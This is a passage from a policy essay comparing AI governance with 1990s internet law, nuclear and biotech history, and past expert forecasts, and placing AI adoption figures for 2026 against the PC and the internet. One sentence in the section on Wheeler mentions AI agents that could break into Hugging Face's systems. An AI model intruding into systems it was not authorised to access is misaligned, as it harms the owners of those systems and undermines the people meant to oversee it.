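Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996, as part of the Communications Decency Act, to undo *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). American defamation law holds publishers, such as newspapers, liable for everything they print, but generally holds distributors, such as bookshops, liable only for material they have reason to know is unlawful. In *Stratton Oakmont*, a New York court treated an online service as a publisher because it had tried to moderate its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that deleted some bad posts became liable for all the others, so the safest policy was to delete nothing.

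Subsection (c)(2) fixed this by protecting services that remove material in good faith. Subsection (c)(1) went further by barring anyone from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Celebrates Section 230…So Should Everybody* (2026) reprints the subsection's 26 words. A person defamed in a post can sue its author but not the website. The protection does not extend to federal criminal law or copyright.

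The scope of Section 230(c)(1) was not obvious in 1996. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its immunity even if someone reports a particular harmful post and the service does nothing. That ended distributor liability online. Carson says later courts extended the immunity to recommendation algorithms and product design.

The same Congress was willing to regulate the internet. Other parts of the Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck them down in 1997.

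### The Telecommunications Act, the 1997 framework and the tax moratorium

The Communications Decency Act was part of the much larger Telecommunications Act of 1996. Until then, telephone, cable and broadcasting companies had worked under separate rules. Digital technology could carry calls and video over the same lines, so Congress let these companies enter each other's markets. In exchange, the established telephone companies had to open their networks to competitors. To enforce that bargain, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) completed more than 100 rulemakings and other actions, according to *Governing the AI transition* (Brookings, 2026), by former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler. He also points out that the Act did not address the emerging internet.

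The Clinton administration set out its own policy in July 1997, in a framework for electronic commerce. It wanted the private sector to lead and to regulate itself wherever appropriate. It opposed new taxes on online commerce and said that where governments had to act, their laws should be minimal and predictable. It also warned that rules written for a specific technology would probably be out of date by the time they passed. Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997), but the framework was not a statute and could not bind the states.

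People who cite the framework today tend to leave out its conditions. The administration promised to "reevaluate this policy" if self-regulation did not protect privacy effectively. It also said that government action might be needed to protect children's data, and that the market alone might not keep electronic payments safe. Congress acted on the warning about children in 1998, with a law requiring websites to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. It has never passed a general privacy law. So the light rules of 1997 were supposed to be provisional, but the government reviewed them in only a few areas.

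The Internet Tax Freedom Act, also from 1998, stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access. It also banned taxes that singled out online commerce and multiple taxes on the same transaction. It did not otherwise change the states' power to regulate the internet.

### How Washington uses the 1990s in its debates on AI

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a hearing in May 2025 with this history. According to the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he asked Congress to learn from "the dawn of the internet". He credited the Telecommunications Act and the tax moratorium with five years of record gains in productivity and investment. He promised a bill modelled on that approach, which would prevent "needless state overregulation" and create a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out products with some rules relaxed.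 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him that what happened with the internet needed to happen again. Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm had also praised Clinton's approach in a 2024 article, according to Lawfare.

Think tanks have used this history to argue for legislation. In *Adam Thierer Testimony* (2025), Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, tells a House subcommittee that the internet was largely "born free" and that AI should be too. He proposes a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules, modeled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Existing law on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply. In his September 2025 testimony to a second hearing, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he also cites the Telecommunications Act and the Clinton framework as precedents. He asks Congress to override state rules on the most advanced models and let federal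 bodies oversee their safety.

The tax act is a weak precedent for an AI moratorium, because it took away only the power to levy certain taxes, whereas a moratorium would take away much of the power to regulate a technology. States went on making rules for the internet after 1998, and Richards (2025), in *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, lists what a ban would have prevented. Without those state laws, companies would not have to publish privacy policies or tell customers when hackers steal their data, and they could use facial recognition without consent. Richards goes too far when he says that people would also still be afraid to give out their credit card details online, because federal law had limited cardholders' losses from fraud since the 1970s. But he shows that states regulated the internet for decades while the industry thrived.

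The act's history also gives reason to doubt that a pause on state AI laws would be temporary. Cruz said that the act began as a ten-year moratorium, but the R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’* gives three years. Thierer himself notes that Congress made it permanent in 2016. The permanent ban on discriminatory taxes does little damage, but a ban on state AI laws would matter much more if it became permanent, especially if Congress had passed nothing to replace them.

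Thierer's worry about conflicting state laws is more persuasive. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is far fewer laws than the usual warning of "1,000 bills" suggests, but 131 is still a lot for a small company to follow. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group behind the count, gave an example of a real conflict at a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require companies to verify a user's age and also restrict the personal information they could use to do it. A national law could settle such a conflict without overriding everything else the states have done.

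### From a moratorium to a federal standard

Congress has so far refused to copy the 1998 model. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following month, a coalition of groups wrote to Congress asking for temporary preemption, in which federal law overrides state law (Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026).

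The proposals of 2026 offered more in return for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June, which became the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it would stop states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block dangerous models. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor was by then rewriting it so that stricter state laws would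 still apply.

The Clinton framework had no counterpart to a federal agency that can block a product. Politicians still calling for a single national rulebook have kept the uniformity of the 1990s approach, but many have given up its light regulation. Even the three-year limit in the FRONTIER Act seemed too long to Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, who told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

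### The network before 1990

A history of the internet that starts in 1969 offers little support for leaving it to the market. Until about 1990, the US government paid for the main networks and decided who could join them. The NSF's rules reserved its backbone for research and education. Publicly funded researchers developed the open protocols that later let a new company reach every user without a telephone company's permission. Richards says Silicon Valley also depended from the beginning on defence contracts and on laws that protected inventions and investors.

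The lesson of this stage is that governments should fund research and support open standards. At Cruz's hearing, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for continued investment in the NSF and more work on technical standards. She did not cite the early internet, though it would have been a good precedent. Cruz starts his account after the public spending had already produced results, so he gives light regulation the credit for growth that also required a quarter of a century of government support.

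The organizations developing AI today are unlike those that built the early network. A government that wanted to repeat the policy of 1969 would have to build a public alternative to an existing private industry.

### The internet after 2016

Choosing a later date changes the lesson again. In 2015, 74% of American Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*. The article calls the 2016 election a major turning point. Democrats came to blame the platforms for spreading falsehoods, and Republicans accused them of suppressing conservatives. Parents worried about what the apps were doing to their children. A few companies had also become very powerful. Wheeler describes how Google and Facebook grew on an open network and then built closed systems that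 protected them from new competitors, while the public suffered lost privacy, misinformation and harm to children.

The European Union responded with the Digital Services Act of 2022. A host in Europe loses its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act promptly, which resembles the distributor rule that *Zeran* abolished in the United States. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to minors, elections and public debate, and pay for independent audits. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

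Congress has changed much less. It narrowed Section 230 in 2018 for cases of sex trafficking, and when the Senate held a hearing on the law's thirtieth anniversary in March 2026, senators still seemed sceptical of full repeal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026). Cruz, who also chaired that hearing, used his opening statement to accuse large technology companies of misusing Section 230 to silence Americans (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz*). He can consistently admire the light rules of 1996 and dislike this result, but doing so concedes that a rule made for a young industry can work badly once it matures.

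### The case against early immunity for AI

Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, bases his argument on that later stage. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", meaning a law that decides who will govern an industry rather than how. Because it gave companies immunity, courts never got to decide, case by case, when a platform should be liable for harm. State legislatures could not decide this either, because federal law overrode them. By the time the harms were clear, the companies were rich enough to resist any change.

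He thinks blocking state AI laws without a federal replacement would do the same thing faster. If Congress wants to override the states, he says, it should replace their laws with real federal rules. These could include liability standards that agencies update as the technology changes, independent audits, and compulsory insurance that costs more for more capable systems.

Carson's comparison works best against a bill that would stop people from suing under ordinary state law, and is weaker against a narrow one like the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the act keeps generally applicable law and state protections for minors, so someone injured by an AI product could still go to court. Carson also calls the consequences of Section 230 "nearly uncorrectable", which may be slightly too strong. It took thirty years,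 but in 2026 Meta and Google lost a case about the design of their apps, and Legis1 says the verdict could open the way for thousands of similar claims if it survives their appeal.

Some lawyers want an equivalent of Section 230 for AI. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says in the Daily Journal's *As lawyers and lawmakers tackle AI, the 1990s loom large* (2024) that companies that make generative models need "liability breathing room". He says digital audio tape, a recording format from the 1980s, disappeared because governments regulated it so early that nobody wanted anything to do with it.

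Section 230 is an odd model for protecting AI companies, because it shields a host from liability for what other people write. When a chatbot produces a defamatory sentence, there may be no other author to sue. Carson argues that the company chose the training data, tuned the model and released it, so the existing text of Section 230 should not protect the company. Goldman's concern about crushing liability may still be right, but Congress would have to justify a new immunity on its own merits. That immunity would leave some victims with nobody to sue, which the 1996 law was not meant to do.

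The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects the idea that earlier rules would have prevented the problems of social media. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (January 2025) points out that people still disagree about what a better online world would look like. Some want platforms to remove more content, and others want less removed. Even where most people share a goal, as with privacy, Congress has been unable to agree on the details. ITIF also argues that rules can backfire and that nobody in 2005 could have predicted the social media of 2025.

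This is a good argument against writing detailed rules early. It is much weaker against a duty to report accidents or pay for damage, because legislators can impose those without predicting what the technology will become. And if nobody can foresee what AI will do, it is just as risky to promise AI companies immunity or to forbid the states to act for ten years. Carson and Richards start from the same uncertainty and conclude that Congress should leave the law free to develop.

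ITIF also asks how policymakers could have agreed twenty years ago on questions that still divide them. The polling in the CSIS article suggests that agreement might have been easier then, because the parties had not yet taken opposite sides. But in 2015 they agreed mainly that technology companies were good for the country, and legislatures pass few rules when they hold that view.

### Whether light rules caused the growth, the harm or both

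Both sides assume that the laws of the 1990s had large effects, but their evidence is little more than timing and testimony. Larry Sonsini, a lawyer who advised Google and Netscape in the 1990s, told the Daily Journal that light regulation was necessary for the internet's growth. He also thinks it allowed disinformation to spread and contributed to young people's dependence on their phones. He was close to the events, but his clients benefited from light regulation.

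Cruz relies on a comparison with Europe. He says that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. But he attributes the gap to technology and shale, and internet law did not cause the growth in shale gas. The Daily Journal reports that governments around the world largely copied the Clinton approach. To the extent that Europe did, the approach can't explain why Europe fell behind. Cruz would need to show which European rules were different in those years and how much they cost.

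American copyright law provides a better test because it applied a different rule to many of the same companies. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host that ignores a valid notice about pirated material can lose its protection. YouTube, which launched in 2005, therefore had nearly complete immunity if a user's video defamed someone, but only conditional protection if the video infringed copyright. It still became enormous, which suggests that platforms could have grown large without the immunity that *Zeran* gave them for harmful posts they already knew about.

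The test isn't decisive. Copyright lawsuits quickly ended Napster, an early file-sharing service, so liability can shut down a company. Hosts that fear lawsuits also delete lawful material to be safe, and complaints about defamation are harder to judge than complaints about a copied film. Still, the light rules most likely contributed to both the growth and the harm, through different provisions. Websites could hardly have published millions of strangers' posts if they had been liable for each one from the moment it appeared. Immunity that continued after a website had been warned probably contributed less to growth, and it removed a reason to deal with known dangers.

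Section 230 also cannot be responsible for everything that went wrong, because Europe has had disinformation and teenage anxiety without an American-style immunity. Much of the trouble comes from a business model in which companies earn more the longer people stay on an app.

### Wheeler on legislating in the middle of a transition

Wheeler uses the Telecommunications Act to consider how to write a law while the technology is still changing. Legislators tend to imagine the future in terms of what they already know. He thinks Congress partly avoided this mistake in 1996 by addressing market power instead of trying to predict the technology. He wants AI law to do the same by regulating how dominant companies behave.

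The chokepoint in telecommunications was the line into a customer's home, and Wheeler sees possible chokepoints for AI in chips, cloud computing, models and the applications built on them. A company that controls one of these could keep competitors out of the next. He proposes an expert agency that would first make companies offer essential inputs, such as computing power and access to models, on fair terms, subject to national security and safety. It would then oversee the results through audits, consumer protection and competition law. He insists on this order because auditing a system requires access to it.

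That last step treats two kinds of access as the same. An auditor can inspect a model without competitors being able to buy it, just as a bank examiner can read a bank's accounts without publishing them. Safety audits therefore don't have to wait for a competitive market. They would still be needed in one, because OpenAI's agents could have broken into Hugging Face however many rivals OpenAI had.

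Wheeler also acknowledges that in the end "scale won". Telephone and cable companies merged, broadcasting became more concentrated, and much of the old AT&T recombined despite the 1996 Act, which was designed to promote competition. He concludes that competition policy needs constant vigilance. A sceptic could reply that the Act was backed by an expert agency and more than 100 regulatory actions, and still failed to prevent this consolidation. Anyone proposing the same approach for AI should explain what the new agency would do differently, such as blocking the kinds of mergers that the FCC allowed.

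## What people at each stage expected, and what happened

Endpoint matching can be no more reliable than the forecast of AI it uses. People at each of the earlier stages also made forecasts, and enough time has passed to check them.

### When the Soviet Union would have the bomb

This should have been an easy question. As the historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American forecasters had to consider only one rival and one technology, which their own country had already built.

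Gordin collected many of the estimates in the table below. The earliest comes from *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote eight weeks before Hiroshima. Irving Langmuir's estimate comes from Time's *World War III Preview*, and the last two come from *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a survey of six decades of nuclear forecasts.

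| Forecaster | Date | Estimate | Bomb expected in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 to 4 years after the first demonstration | 1948–49 |
| Leo Szilárd, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably nearer 20 | 1960–65 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Irving Langmuir, chemist | 1946 | 3 years | 1949 |
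| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| US intelligence | 1946 | 4 to 7 years | 1950–53 |
| CIA | August 1949 | About 4 years | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA circulated that last estimate. According to Houghton's *Industrial Hubris* (2014), President Truman had thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement. In late 1950, the CIA abolished the office responsible for its estimates. Steury's *Dissecting Soviet Analysis, 1946-50* lists the failure to predict the test as the main specific complaint against the office.

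Groves had run the Manhattan Project and knew more about building a bomb than anyone else, yet his forecast was among the worst. Gordin explains that Groves saw industry as the hard part and had secretly cornered 97% of the world's known uranium, which most forecasters did not know. Shortages of uranium and industrial equipment did slow the Soviets, but Groves had not allowed for Stalin's power to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. The physicists' forecasts were closer, though they understood Soviet industry no better than Groves did.

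Many forecasters also did not specify what they were predicting. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, testing one, or having enough bombs and aircraft to attack the United States. This vagueness let people repeat the same estimate for years. Gordin finds that those who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

### The arms race and cheap electricity

Franck and colleagues were right about the arms race as well as the date. They expected the race to begin no later than "the morning after" the United States revealed the bomb, and they doubted that secrecy or control of uranium would protect the country for more than a few years.

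The Franck Report of June 1945 was less accurate about what the nuclear arms race would be like. It predicted that in ten years an atomic bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. The bomb tested that July was already about that powerful, and in 1954 the United States tested one with the force of 15 million tons. The report also warned that an enemy would hide bombs in American cities and set them off without warning, because the threat of retaliation might not deter it. Without an international agreement, the only protection it identified was to scatter the country's factories and people so widely that no area of 500 square miles was worth attacking. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Luck may have played a part, but the threat of retaliation has deterred attacks much better than the report predicted, and breaking up the cities would have been a colossal waste.

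The best-known forecast about nuclear power was far more optimistic. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter" (*Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, Today in Science History). He also expected them to live much longer and to know famine only from history books. Terzic (2018) notes in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* that the electricity promise remains unfulfilled. Nuclear plants now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity.

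### How many countries would have the bomb

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. This implied that every capable country would build them, but the claim was doubtful even as a description of the past. Two years later Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, whose estimates Yusuf reproduces, judged that Canada, which had chosen not to build a bomb, had been able to since 1957.

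In February 1963 the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. The following month Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were 6 in 1970 and 7 in 1975, counting India after its 1974 test.

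Later forecasters were no more accurate. By 1966 Beaton had become much gloomier and thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. The actual number that year was about eight. In 1975 the CIA listed ten more countries with the means and motive to build nuclear explosives. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build them, as did North Korea, which was not on the list. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states.

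Yusuf's main explanation is that the early forecasters looked at what countries could build and paid too little attention to what those countries wanted. Until China's test in 1964, most of them also worried about rich industrial states such as Sweden and West Germany, but none of the countries that have built a bomb since then belonged to that group, except Israel on some definitions.

### Escaped bacteria and modified crops

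The biologists of 1975 feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread disease, but they gave no numbers, so it is harder to judge how accurate they were. Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause, wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since then had endangered public health. Some people now suspect that the Covid-19 virus was engineered, but nobody has shown that it was.

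Engineered organisms did get out of control, but the best-known cases involve crops. In 2000 American food companies recalled taco shells because they contained StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. Health officials investigated complaints of allergic reactions and found no evidence that the maize had caused them.

Laboratory containment could not settle the biggest disputes. From 1998 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for about six years, and the United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. Shoppers demanded labels, and farmers fought seed companies over patents. The scientists at Asilomar had briefly warned that large-scale use in agriculture might cause serious problems, but they were thinking of biological hazards. Their agenda did not include who would own the seeds or whether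 people would want to eat the food.

They also assumed that engineered DNA would stay inside laboratories. Researchers now design microbes to live outside the lab, including bacteria that could repair cracks in concrete. John Marken, a researcher at Caltech, told Michigan Public that this goes against how people thought about containment fifty years ago.

### Internet failure and internet freedom

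In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll made fun of the internet in *Newsweek*. He didn't believe that people would soon buy books and newspapers online, or that an online database would ever replace the daily paper. Amazon opened its online bookshop that July. Stoll's complaint that the internet was full of unchecked information has proved more accurate than his predictions.

Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for connecting office computers, went further that December and predicted in the trade magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. It did not, and in 1997 he blended his column with water and ate it in front of a conference audience.

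Other people expected the internet to free everyone from government control. On 8 February 1996, the day President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. He told governments that they had no authority online and no means of enforcement that internet users had reason to fear. He wrote that anyone, anywhere, would be able to express any belief without being forced into silence.

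Barlow was partly right, since billions of people can now publish online at almost no cost. But China blocks much of the foreign internet, and European regulators can impose enormous fines on platforms. Barlow worried so much about governments that he largely overlooked the companies that would later decide what people could post.

Congress also overlooked the companies that would become powerful. It aimed its 1996 rules at telephone and cable companies, but these companies used those networks without owning them. According to Brookings, their business depends on predicting what people will click on, buy and believe. Legislators worried about children seeing pornography, but they did not anticipate apps designed to keep children looking at a screen, or companies that collect data on everything children do there.

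### Which errors matter for choosing rules

These forecasters misjudged the timing, size or kind of effect. Groves and the CIA correctly expected a Soviet bomb but got the date wrong. Kennedy was right about the kind of trouble but overestimated how much there would be. Stoll underestimated the internet. Congress in 1996 and the biologists in 1975 prepared for one kind of effect, but a different kind followed.

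Misjudging the timing matters most when a policy depends on keeping a lead. An American official who believed Groves in 1945 had little reason to offer the Soviets generous terms, because he thought the American lead would last until the 1960s. Misjudging the date matters less for a rule that is worth having whenever the danger arrives, as long as the rule is ready in time.

When people misjudge the size of a danger, governments can often correct the error by tightening or loosening a rule, as the National Institutes of Health did with its guidelines on genetic engineering. The corrections may still be expensive. In 1957 US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 long-range missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. Yusuf finds that such exaggerated estimates helped justify a much larger American arsenal than deterrence required.

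The most serious errors are about what kind of problem a technology will cause, because adjusting a rule does not help if it addresses the wrong problem. Stricter laboratory containment could not have settled the argument over food labels. By the time people notice such an error, the technology may be entrenched, as social media was.

A rule can still work when forecasters expect the wrong kind of problem, if it doesn't depend on the details of their forecast. The early nuclear forecasters watched the wrong countries, but this did little harm because the Non-Proliferation Treaty set the same terms for every member without nuclear weapons. Nobody in 1968 had to predict that inspectors would later worry more about North Korea than about Sweden.

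For endpoint matching, then, predicting what power AI will have matters more than predicting when it will have it. Someone who expects AI to have a certain power in five years has still chosen the right precedent if it takes fifteen, but has chosen the wrong one if AI turns out to have a different power.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Kennedy's prediction was never tested, because it described what would happen without efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Asked about talks to ban nuclear tests, he said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers "unless we are successful". That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a partial ban. In 1965 a committee advising President Johnson concluded that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread of the bomb, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*.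 The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed three years later.

Treaties, alliances and penalties for cheating probably mattered a great deal, as CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* argues, but they don't explain every country that has no bomb, because some never wanted one. In 1962, years before the treaty existed, Beaton and Maddox pointed to Canada, Sweden, India and Israel as capable countries that had so far declined to build a bomb. Of the four, only India and Israel later built one. So Kennedy's number was probably too high even for a world without the treaty, though nobody can say by how much.

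The belief that nuclear weapons spread unless someone stops them can also narrow the policies experts consider. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that experts who shared this view of history mostly thought about how to carry out existing policies faster or more forcefully.

The Asilomar fears are easier to test, because the National Institutes of Health later relaxed its containment rules. If strict containment had been preventing outbreaks, some should have followed, but none is known. Ordinary experiments therefore probably posed little danger all along, although this evidence does not cover the most dangerous ones, which remained restricted. The biologists could not have known this in 1974, so the lack of outbreaks does not show that they judged the risk badly.

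A failed forecast is not always a bad one, because people may have acted on it and prevented what it predicted. Anyone using this record to dismiss warnings about a new technology should first check how people responded to the earlier warnings.

The record of forecasts is also short and far from a random sample, since people remember the dramatic or embarrassing ones. They remember Strauss's line about electricity, for example, even though he told his audience that he was speaking only for himself, and a later member of his commission said that nobody took it very seriously, as Wellock recounts in *Too Cheap to Meter*.

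The CIA's rarely quoted *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) appeared three months after Kennedy's news conference. It estimated that eight more countries could afford to build usable nuclear weapons within ten years, but that only China had started and only Israel was likely to follow. It predicted that China's first test would most likely come in late 1964 or later. China tested in October 1964, and Israel had a bomb by 1967. India was the next to test, in 1974, just after the ten years were up.

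Neither Kennedy's forecast nor the CIA's shows how reliable experts usually are. The experts of 1963 will seem alarmist to a reader who knows only Kennedy's forecast and remarkably good to one who knows only the CIA's. A longer list of such forecasts can't show how reliable experts usually are either, because forecasters at each stage read and copied one another, which leaves only a handful of independent cases across all three technologies.

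## Which past stage AI resembles in late 2026

Working out which stage AI has reached today doesn't require a forecast, which could often be wrong. Many of the differences between nuclear technology in 1939 and in 1968 were visible at the time, such as how many countries had the bomb and whether international inspectors existed. Anyone can look up the same kinds of facts for AI.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) also prefers observable tests to a single analogy. He compares AI's risks with those of nuclear technology, its effects on work with those of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread with that of computing over fifty years. He then proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the normal course of a new technology. They cover whether simple trends still predict how well new models perform, whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight,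 whether audits reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether labour markets and the law can adapt within years. These tests could show that AI has departed from that course, but not which past stage it resembles.

### Six stage indicators

Stage indicators, the observable facts used to place a technology at a stage, can do that. Six of them cover most of what earlier comparisons turned on:

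| Indicator | What to look up | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the first mass product | When ordinary people could first use it | No product; up to five years; more than five |
| Share of people using it | Adults who use it at all | None; under half; over half |
| Number of builders | Organisations or states able to make the leading version | None; one; a few; many |
| Demonstrated harm | Whether there has been a demonstration event, as at Hiroshima | None; proven |
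| Binding rules in force | Laws written for the technology | None; national or regional; treaties |
| Means of verification | Whether international inspectors check what countries are doing | No inspectors; inspectors |

The product's age and number of users roughly indicate how entrenched it is. The number of builders shows how many parties would have to agree to a limit. The harm indicator concerns evidence, and the last two indicators describe the means of control.

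Vermeer lists other characteristics that matter for governance, including whether a technology's uses are mainly public or private and whether people agree on its risks. Agreement is hard to measure. Adding a characteristic similar to private use, which is easier to observe, changes the result of the comparison below.

### How Bick, Blandin and Deming compare AI with the PC and the internet

Economists already compare how many people used different technologies the same number of years after each one's first mass product. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) counts from August 1981 for the personal computer, when IBM released its PC, and from April 1995 for the internet, when the National Science Foundation shut down its backbone. For generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request, it counts from the release of ChatGPT in November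 2022.

Bick and colleagues measured AI use with an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, collecting more than 10,000 responses in August and November 2024. They based their question about generative AI closely on one from a 1984 US government survey, which asked people whether they used a computer for their job. They weighted the answers to match the working-age population. A second online panel gave almost identical results, and their figure for ChatGPT was close to one from the Pew Research Center, which sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. So the results probably don't just reflect the habits of people who like answering surveys online.

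At work, AI had spread about as fast as the PC. After two years, 27% of workers used AI, compared with 25% who used computers after three years. Outside work, AI was far ahead, at 34% compared with 5% for the PC. About 39% of adults used AI at work or elsewhere, roughly twice the share who used the internet after two years.

The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts the figure for late 2024 at 45% and finds that AI has spread faster than the PC at work as well as overall. A revision of a few percentage points changed the conclusion about work, so that comparison is less secure than the one for overall use.

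Overall, people have adopted AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Adoption reached 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reaches a similar conclusion using past trends, which suggested that a technology launched in 2022 would take around ten years to spread widely. About 30% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week after roughly two and a half years.

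The comparison depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look even slower. Bick and colleagues say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT, which is an odd method, but the dates are reasonable. The internet's start date also leaves out a quarter of a century of government networks.

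Price is a bigger problem when comparing adoption speeds. A computer was expensive in 1984, and getting online in 1995 took a modem and a subscription, whereas many AI products are free. People will try a free product even if they expect little from it, so fast adoption is weak evidence that AI is more useful than the PC was.

Forecasters have nevertheless used this alignment to predict economic growth. Fortune (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis in which the PC brought significant productivity gains only after eight years and its largest gains in year twelve. If ChatGPT's launch corresponds to the IBM PC's, the gains from AI will start around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034.

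Aligning the two technologies by how many people use them gives a different answer. Computer use rose fairly steadily from 20% in 1984 to 70% in 2003, so it probably passed 62% around 2000, years after the peak in productivity gains. On that basis, AI's biggest gains should already be behind us. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years.

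For productivity, years seem to be the better guide. A plausible reason, given by Fortune, is that the PC's delay came mainly from the effort of reorganising companies to use it. Employees can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but their employer may need years to change how the company works.

### AI's values in late 2026

ChatGPT turned four on 30 November 2026. The best figure for AI use is still the one from May, 62% of working-age American adults. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* still used that figure when the lab updated its summary on 18 November. Only about a quarter of users use AI every day, or roughly 15% of working-age adults.

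Use at work is also broad but shallow. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick et al., Equitable Growth, 2026) reports that the share of workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. But of the individual tasks the paper examined, such as preparing a research report, fewer than 3% are done with AI by most of the people who do them.

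Other measures of individual use give different results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, but its country ranking lists the United States at only 28.3%. A Federal Reserve (2026) analysis cites a review of 16 surveys of AI use at work in mid-2024, whose results ranged from about 5% to 40%. Someone who relies on a single survey could place AI almost anywhere on the internet's adoption curve.

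Estimates of business adoption vary even more. The US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey found that 24.6% of American businesses used AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Yotzov and colleagues put the share of firms using AI at 69%, and Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use it.

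Company size probably explains part of the gap. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) includes a chart of the Census data showing that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI and that smaller firms use it less. A survey that covers firms of every size will therefore give a lower figure than one that mostly reaches large companies.

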